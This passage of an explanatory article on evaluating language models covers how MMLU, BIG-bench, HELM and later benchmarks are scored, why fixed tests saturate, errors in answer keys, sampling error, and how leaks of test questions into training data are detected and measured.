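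The probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which programs calculate as a sum of logarithms:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

This puts long answers at a disadvantage. A two-token answer with a probability of 50% per token has a total probability of 25%, while a five-token answer with 70% per token has only about 17%. If the tester divides each sum of log-probabilities by the number of tokens, the longer answer wins instead. Neither problem arises when a program compares single letters.

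| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower under EleutherAI's program, and Falcon-40B moved from third place to first. Falcon-7B, which was barely above chance under the other two programs, overtook LLaMA-7B. The prompts also differed slightly (EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices"), but the switch from letters to full answers was probably the main cause, since the two programs that used letters mostly gave scores within about two points of each other. EleutherAI's contributors then changed their program to match the original.

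Some companies offer access to their models without revealing token probabilities, so outside testers can only score the text a model writes. For this reason, when Mai and Liang retested 25 models on all 57 subjects with nearly identical prompts, they scored the letter each model wrote. All eight closed models, including GPT-4 and five versions of Claude, scored between 1.4 and 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported. Of the 17 models that anyone could download, 16 came within two points of the reported score. The developers of the closed models may have used prompts that suited their own models better, but they had published too little about their prompts for anyone to check. A standard prompt can also put a model at a disadvantage. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

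Small changes to the questions also affect MMLU scores. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the answers among the four letters, and every model they tested lost accuracy, some more than others. They suggest that leaderboards should also report how many questions each model gets right by chance. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), the score of Microsoft's small model phi-2 on three MMLU subjects fell from 37.7% to 26.3% when unusual symbols such as "œ" and "§" replaced the letters A to D, a change that would hardly affect a person who knew the answers.

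Higher accuracy does not necessarily make a model's choices less dependent on the order of the options. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) counts how often a model's choice changes when the options rotate through the four positions. One way of presenting the questions made a GPT model's choices much steadier without clearly changing its accuracy, so a tester interested in both has to measure them separately.

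### BIG-bench

MMLU covered many subjects, but all in the format of an exam. Two projects from 2022 tried to cover more kinds of task.

The organisers of BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, let anyone submit a task. Reviewers judged the submissions by ten criteria, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and the organisers planned to keep adding tasks so that the benchmark would stay useful for longer than SuperGLUE had. Like MMLU, it was mainly meant for testing models without fine-tuning. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) counts 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions, on topics including childhood development, software and film recommendations. To combine the results, the organisers put each task's score on a scale where 0 is poor and 100 is very good. Human experts should score close to 100, but the best models in 2022 averaged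 less than 20.

Running all 204 tasks is a lot of work, so many researchers came to use a selection of 23 called BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the tasks that the selection's designers excluded: those with more than three parts or fewer than 103 examples, those without human scores, those that used neither multiple choice nor exact match, and those on which a model already beat the average human rater. As with SuperGLUE, this selection ensured that models would initially score below people. GPT-4 later equalled or beat the human scores on 17 of the 23 tasks.

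By early 2025, the best models scored over 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped including it in their reports. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, found that it was easier than it looked. Eight tasks had only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50% on them. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, any shape drawn with three line commands was a triangle. The researchers replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones of the same kind. On these, the best general-purpose model at the time scored 9.8%, and the best model trained for long reasoning scored 44.8%. Both figures are harmonic means, which very low scores on a few tasks pull down sharply.

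### HELM

BIG-bench was built from the tasks its contributors thought of. For HELM, presented in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first drew up a scheme of what people might want to measure, then chose the parts they had the resources to test. A "scenario" in HELM combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about books in English. The scheme showed which parts were untested, and Liang and colleagues list many of them, including question answering in neglected dialects of English.

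HELM had 16 core scenarios and 26 more specialised ones. On the core scenarios, it measured accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency where possible. Robustness is the model's worst result across several altered versions of a question, such as one with typing errors. It can be much lower than accuracy. A Microsoft and NVIDIA model with 530 billion parameters had the third-best accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its robustness was only 38.9%.

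HELM's main gain came from running every model under the same conditions. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations, normally with the same five solved examples. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the original papers for T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. HELM raised the average coverage to 96%. Running the commercial models cost about $38,000, and the others took about 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processors.

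These results allowed comparisons that nobody could have made from the published papers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall. Anthropic's model came third, just behind the Microsoft and NVIDIA model, which was ten times its size. Both text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model had been further trained to follow instructions, which Liang and colleagues concluded was an efficient way to improve accuracy. But the comparison included so few such models that other differences between the companies could also have contributed to their accuracy.

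HELM ranks models by their mean win rate, as *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) explains. If a model beats 20 of the 29 others on a scenario, its win rate there is 20/29, or 69%, and its mean win rate is the average over the core scenarios. This avoids adding up scores in different units. But a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by 40 points, and adding another model to the table can change the order of two already in it.

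Testing models under identical conditions can also favor one of them. Liang and colleagues compared Anthropic's model with Meta's OPT on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, in two ways, each time using the same method for both models. When they showed each option in a separate prompt and corrected for how likely its wording was in general, OPT led by 58.6% to 55.8%. When they showed all the options together, as in an exam, Anthropic's model led by 69.6% to 30.9%. Letting each model use its best method would give Anthropic's model a lead of 11 points, but the conditions would no longer be the same.

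Even a single model's score could depend on which solved examples were in the prompt. With three random choices of examples, GPT-3's F1 score on one set of questions was 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636. Most models varied much less on most scenarios, typically by under 0.03, but a reader who sees only one score can't tell how much it would change with different examples.

### Can any collection of tasks be general?

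HELM's designers admitted that their list was incomplete. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that no list could be complete enough to measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

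Raji and colleagues see the same lack of system in GLUE and ImageNet. They argue that a benchmark can test a general ability only if its designers derive the tasks from a theory of that ability. GLUE's designers chose from tasks that colleagues found interesting, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. Success on GLUE shows at most that a model can transfer what it learns between these particular tasks. Adding more tasks would not solve the problem, because the larger collection would still be specific and finite.

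They also object to averaging accuracies across tasks, citing the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises, but even 99% is a little worrying for deciding which mushrooms to eat, so an average of the two has no clear meaning.

Raji and colleagues' paper predates MMLU's popularity, but much of its criticism applies to MMLU too. The students who compiled MMLU took questions from exams that happened to be free online, and its subjects include US foreign policy but no other country's. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks, and study broader abilities by analysing errors and building tests for particular weaknesses, much as HANS does for inference.

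Defenders of broad tests can reply that a test can predict performance on tasks it leaves out. HELM's results partly support this. text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model on all nine core question-answering scenarios, and it won over 90% of its comparisons with other models across all 16 core scenarios. This would almost never happen if skill at one task were unrelated to skill at another. Someone who had seen the results for only half of the scenarios could have made a good guess about the winner on the other half.

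This answers part of the objection. A test can predict results on other tests without measuring general ability. HELM's scenarios are mostly short text tasks, so its results are weak evidence about anything very different. The tests could also become less predictive if developers trained their models specifically for them. Even among short text tasks, a model with a good average can do badly at the one job someone needs it for. On the task of deciding whether a study belonged in a systematic review of research, text-davinci-002 scored 40.8%, the second-worst result of all the models, while several others scored 97.5%.

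## Why fixed tests stop separating the best models

By mid-2024, the best models from several companies all scored about 88% on MMLU, so the test was little help in choosing between them. GLUE had reached this state in about a year. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if the top scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score achievable in practice. If five models all score about 20%, the test has only stagnated, because a better model could still score much higher. The definition doesn't use the human baseline, since models can score above it and still be far apart.

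Saturation on a valid test, where every model gets nearly everything right, shows that the models can do the task. But scores also bunch together because the scale ends at 100%, some of the listed answers are wrong, and a limited number of questions leaves room for luck.

### The ceiling

If model B makes half as many mistakes as model A, it leads by ten points when A scores 80%, but by only one point when A scores 98%. A company that corrects every mistake by hand would save half the work by switching to B in either case, but a one-point lead looks trivial on a leaderboard.

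Reporting two models' error rates (2% against 1%) makes the difference between them easier to see but adds no evidence. On a test of 198 questions, they would differ by about two correct answers.

Stricter scoring can separate the best models again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and four close variants of a prompt, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of this wider spread is arithmetic, since a model that is right 98% of the time gets four in a row 92% of the time, while one that is right 96% of the time does so 85% of the time. The stricter score still matters to anyone who wants to use a model unsupervised.

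### Errors in the answer key

MMLU's real ceiling is below 100%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, which 14 experts rechecked. The experts first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether the answer key listed that option. They also traced questions to their original sources where they could.

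More than 9% of the 5,700 questions were faulty. Adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology, by far the worst subject, 57% of the questions were faulty and 33% had a wrong answer in the key.

Many of the faults look like copying errors. In college chemistry, the end of a long question sometimes became option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In formal logic, one answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although they mean the same thing.

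What could a model that is always right expect to score on MMLU? It gets all the sound questions, or 93.51%. If it loses the mark on every faulty question, that is its final score. If it happens to match the key on a quarter of the faulty ones, as it would by guessing, its expected score is

93.51 + 0.25 × 6.49 ≈ 95.1%

The practical ceiling is therefore about 94% or 95%, and the models at 88% were only six or seven points below it.

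For virology, the same calculation gives 43% to 57%. Yet several models scored 60% there, above the expected range for a model that is always right. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and suggest that these models had memorised the answer key during training. A flagged question may also be clear enough for a model to work out the intended answer.

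Errors in a test can also change the ranking. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th in virology on all the questions but joint first on those without errors. The sample had only 43 error-free virology questions, though, so a single question separated joint first place (93%) from fifth (91%).

### Sampling error

If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score, which measures how much it depends on the choice of questions, is

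SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 90% on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, this gives √(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,000), or about 0.25 percentage points. For 90% on a test of 198 questions, it gives about 2.1 points. The 95% margins of error are about 0.5 and 4.2 points either way.

When two models are compared, chance affects both scores. If their results were independent, two models near 90% on the 198-question test would have to be almost six points apart before the gap exceeded its 95% margin. Since both models answer the same questions, a tester can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose model A gets 12 questions right that model B gets wrong, and B gets 6 right that A gets wrong. A leads by 6/198, or 3.0 points, but the standard error of that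 lead is about √(12 + 6)/198, or 2.1 points, so the lead could still easily be luck.

The problem gets worse as scores approach 100%. An independent comparison needs about 210 questions for a gap between 90% and 95% to exceed its margin of error, but over 1,100 for a gap between 98% and 99%, even though the better model makes half as many mistakes as the other in both cases.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urges researchers to treat model evaluations as experiments and report their statistical noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating this noise, cites Miller's result that standard errors can be more than three times the usual figure after accounting for answers that are not independent, such as repeated attempts at one question. It also reanalyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were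 not statistically significant.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks that are in wide use or fill gaps in the types covered. For each one, they took the gap between the first and fifth models, divided it by its standard error to get R, and calculated a saturation index:

S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the differences between the top five scores are within the noise and close to 0 when the scores are well separated. It was at least 0.7 on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level the researchers class as high saturation.

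The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is much less certain than their order from most to least saturated, because it depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in the standard error with its square root, to stop a few enormous datasets from dominating the results. For a test of 198 questions on which the top five models score between 90% and 94%, this gives an index of 0.86, or highly saturated, while the actual number of questions gives 0.11. When the researchers used the actual numbers for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same one of five categories.

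Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of those under two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age and number of questions were the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that included other properties. Tests with more questions were less saturated, which partly follows from the formula for saturation.

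Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence about whether secrecy helps. Tests curated by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give BIG-Bench Hard as one example, although the best models had already saturated it by early 2025. They acknowledge that public leaderboards often omit newer models, which may explain why the benchmark still looked unsaturated.

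### Harder questions

The most common response to saturation is to write a harder test. Five of these show different ways of making questions difficult.

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) revised MMLU by removing questions that most of a group of weaker models could answer and adding harder ones from other sources. It also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, so random guessing scores about 10%. GPT-4o scored about 88% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro.

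For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues paid people who had or were studying for doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry to write multiple-choice questions that outsiders could not answer by searching the web. Other experts in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. A subset called GPQA Diamond has 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the outsiders got wrong.

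*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used leading models to filter its questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors submitted questions from their own specialities, and the organisers sent a question to expert reviewers only if those models had failed it. The final set has 2,500 questions.

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, began in November 2024 with 300 unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, and the leading models solved under 2% of them. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these by doing a few weeks of research and condensing the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run Python code while it works, then submits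 a short program that returns its answer.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) is hard for models in a different way. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the model has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and at least two people solved each one within two attempts. The designers removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules, and many of the remaining ones combine several rules or make a rule depend on context.

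| Benchmark | Score near launch | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 72.6% (June 2024) | about 90% (November 2025) | 17 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (November 2023) | 91.9% (November 2025) | 24 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (January 2025) | 37.5% (November 2025) | 10 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
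| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 months |

The later scores in the first three rows are from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which took Humanity's Last Exam without tools. They are a year old and understate what models can do now. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. In October, it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on HLE-Diamond in November, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The ARC-AGI-2 result is from GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes it from ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize had already moved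 on to interactive environments with ARC-AGI-3.

When these tests were released, the best models scored far below the maximum on all of them except MMLU-Pro. The tests could separate the best models for another year or two, but some of them made the problems with answer keys and sampling error worse.

### Why hard tests have more errors and fewer questions

Fewer people can check the answers to harder questions. Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with a wrong listed answer. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have the wrong answer listed, and a model can answer 80% of the sound ones. The model fails 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. About a fifth of the questions kept are therefore faulty, compared with a twentieth of those submitted.

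Reviewers can remove some errors in a test's answer key, but not all. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research non-profit, checked text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the listed answers.

FrontierMath had no such filter, but its problems were so difficult that errors went unnoticed anyway. QbitAI reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of them.

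Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another 7, after models had become good enough to help find the errors. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems would have been marked wrong, a model that was always right would have scored 62%. This hardly mattered while the best models scored 5%, but it would soon have made Tier 4 look saturated well below what models could do.

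Hard questions are also expensive, so there are fewer of them. The private part of the corrected Tier 4 has 41 problems, so each is worth 2.4 points. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 problems solved, and Claude Fable 5's 90.2% to 37. GPT-5 Pro set an earlier record of 13% by beating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by a single problem, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

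Even large differences in scores can be hard to interpret on so few problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the original Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 Epoch had withheld. The model did better on the withheld problems, the opposite of what critics would expect, but the 30-point difference was not statistically significant.

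The rise from 5% to 97.6% is still real. It is far too large to be sampling error, and correcting 19 problems could explain only part of it. Epoch had once written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026, every problem had been solved by at least one model. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last one to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

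Epoch's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), has no answer key that could contain errors. It consists of 68 conjectures from a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so no one needs to know the solution in advance. Each model can spend up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. The test is currently too hard to separate those four, which is the opposite problem from saturation.

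### Questions written against the current model

Researchers can keep changing the questions instead of making one very hard test. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) is a website built for this. A person writes a question for a live model and sees its answer immediately. If the model is wrong, other people check the writer's own answer, and the question joins the dataset if they agree with it. Once the dataset is large enough, researchers can train a better model on it, put that model on the site and begin another round.

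In a round on film reviews, for example, someone might write "I'd have enjoyed it more with my eyes shut." If the model labels this as praise, the writer has found a weakness. Once a new model labels such jokes correctly, people have to find other weaknesses, so the examples get harder as the models improve. The other early tasks on Dynabench were inference, question answering and hate speech detection.

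Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that this approach doesn't solve the main problem. They set out four criteria for a good benchmark. A model that does well on it should also do well on the same task elsewhere. The labels should be correct and unambiguous, and the test should have enough statistical power to detect differences that matter. It should also expose harmful social biases instead of rewarding them.

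They object to questions written against a model on the basis of the first criterion, because such questions measure that particular model's weaknesses. Suppose the model handles negation perfectly but misses sarcasm. Writers will soon give up on negation and fill the dataset with sarcasm. A new model that understands sarcasm but misreads "not" would then get a high score, although negation is far more common in ordinary reviews.

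A test can even rank the weaker model higher. Suppose model A answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly and model B answers 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the test consists only of questions that A failed, A scores 0% by construction and B scores about 85%.

Kiela and colleagues accept that they can't allow for models that don't exist yet. They reply that writers can work against several different models at once, so that the questions don't depend on the quirks of one, and that new rounds will expose weaknesses the earlier ones missed. In the example, writers would find the sarcastic model's trouble with negation as soon as it was the model on the site. Researchers can also keep ordinary questions alongside the adversarial ones, which would show that A is better overall.

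There is some evidence that many rounds cover a wider range of problems. Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected 20 rounds of inference questions on a small set of passages. A model trained on them made 26% fewer errors on a separate expert-written test than one trained on ordinary questions. If the writers had only found oddities of the models they were trying to fool, the training should not have helped this much. But good training data can still make an unfair test. Results from different rounds are also not directly comparable, so a test that keeps changing does not provide the simple record of progress that GLUE and MMLU did.

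Bowman and Dahl's objection also applies to Humanity's Last Exam, because its organisers kept only questions that a few models had failed, much as SuperGLUE's designers kept tasks that were hard for BERT. A later model with different weaknesses could score higher without being any better on the discarded questions.

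## How test questions leak into training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, may explain why some models did suspiciously well on MMLU's faulty virology questions. Contamination is hard to avoid when developers train on much of the public internet, and it can happen even if no one means to cheat.

### Four routes

The simplest kind of leak is a copy of the test questions in the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, mentions web pages that quote test questions and public datasets that include a benchmark's test portion. Copies can remain even after developers try to filter them out. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the filtered training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found about half of ZebraLogic,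 a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported scores. The developers have since fixed the error.

Training data can also contain a test question in different words. A Spanish translation of the umbrella question contains the same problem, and so does an English version about a café that sold 340 coffees in March and 425 in April. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can stay in the training data after a developer has deleted the original question.

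A third route is synthetic data, text that models write for training other models. If someone asks a model for a thousand problems like those in a test, some will be close variants of the test questions, and whoever later trains a model on them may not know where they came from.

Developers can prepare a model for a test without training it on the test questions. They can train it on thousands of word problems with the same length and layout as those in the test, or train several versions and release the one that scores best.

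To find out what a model has learned, a tester has to change the questions. If the model answers 25% to the umbrella question but fails when April's sales are changed to 510, it has memorised the answer. If it can solve new percentage problems in the style of the test but has not improved on other arithmetic tests, it has had narrow preparation. If it has improved on those tests as well, it has learned some arithmetic. Exact copies of test questions can lead to pure memorising, and tuning towards a test's format is narrow preparation. Paraphrases and synthetic variants can have either effect.

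### What copies and near-copies do to a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured memorisation by training small models from scratch on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Ten copies made little difference, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to about zero. The gain also shrank when the models chose their words with more randomness, since one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution.

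The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as GPT-3. Without the copies, it could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little skill that the extra training could have improved.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They found that this mostly prepared the model for that particular test. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It rose just as much on the half with no counterpart in the training data, whose answers the model can't have memorised. The model's score on a related test, TrueDetective, stayed at about 28%, but random guessing would score 24%, so this is weak evidence that the skill did not transfer.

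The researchers then tried a more realistic rate of near-copies. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples were near-copies of any given question in MBPP, a test of short Python tasks. When they added near-copies of MuSR questions at this rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than after clean training. The rate was realistic for each question, but they applied it to 125 questions at once, so near-copies of a single benchmark made up 5% of the training examples.

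The effect also varied between tests. Training on near-copies of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind of near-copy lowered the score. Training on near-copies of MBPP tasks raised the score on a different programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had learned some programming that was useful beyond MBPP.

Near-copies were common in Olmo 3's real training data, with at least one for every MBPP task and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. However, the definition is broad, and a training example counts if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. One match is a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code will contain. Calling this a leak would be odd, but the model's score on such tasks is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

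### Looking for traces of a test

Developers who have the training data can search it for runs of words that also occur in a test. GPT-3's developers looked for 13 words in a row, and K2-Horizon's looked for eight. K2-Horizon's developers searched for text from 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 on which they report results. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched.

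An eight-word search would catch "sold 340 umbrellas in March and 425 in", but not the café version or the Spanish translation. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' filters on the near-copies they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. All the filters together removed 11% of the near-copies for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Matching also causes false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) notes that SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which is in most training data anyway.

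Some test designers make the search easier with a marker string, a long random code they put in every test file. BIG-bench introduced this in 2022. Developers can discard any document that contains the code, and outsiders can ask a finished model to recite it. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both recite the code, as could several earlier models.

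Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. This doesn't follow, because the code also appears in blog posts about testing that contain no test questions. A Google employee replied in the discussion that the company filters by the text of the questions instead, which also catches copies pasted without the code. The two methods miss different documents, so a developer could use both.

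Outsiders can also give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it completes the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a selection from MATH. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact original question, about powers of 2, and then solved it. A version specialised in mathematics completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On newer questions from LiveMathBench, both completed 0%.

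This contamination had already misled researchers. Several teams had reported that Qwen's mathematics scores improved even when they rewarded its answers at random during training. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with freshly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains.

The completion method misses a model that has learned the answer but can't recite the question. It can also give false alarms when the missing part is short. When shown the first 80% of each LiveMathBench question, Llama completed 5% of them exactly, presumably because some endings are easy to guess.

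Oren and colleagues' test relies on the order of the questions. Three questions can appear in six orders, and a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published one. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The researchers divide a test into about 50 blocks and calculate for each block

s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

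where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Without contamination, s should average about zero. If its average is well above zero, a standard statistical test shows how unlikely that would be by chance. The tester can therefore set the rate of false alarms in advance, which the other methods don't allow.

To test their method, Oren and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets with at least ten copies and missed the three with a single copy. In further trials, it became reliable at about four copies. They then tried it on LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B and other public models, and found little evidence that these had been trained on the eight benchmarks they checked. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same method on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tested except one.

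The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order of the questions is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues had to exclude 14 of MMLU's 57 subjects because the method flagged models that could not have seen them. The method also can't detect paraphrased questions or reordered copies of a test, and it requires token probabilities, which some closed models don't provide.

Contamination is harder to detect in models trained to reason at length. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods on deliberately contaminated models. Even brief reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, weakened the signs of contamination but left the scores inflated.

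### GSM1k

Another approach is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems published by OpenAI in 2021. In one of their new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit, so he has to sell them at $44 each.

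The comparison works only if the new test, GSM1k, is as hard as the old one. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one with the same number of steps. The writers did not use language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched GSM8K's in size.

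They then compared the two tests in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test was if anything slightly easier.
- Two models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both.

The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k in almost every size and version. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The best models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, scored about the same on both tests, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

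Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. It had trained on synthetic data about solution steps, so it may have learned the reasoning without seeing the questions. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

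Memorising therefore explains only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to GSM8K, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

The best models may have lost so little because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved over half of the new problems.

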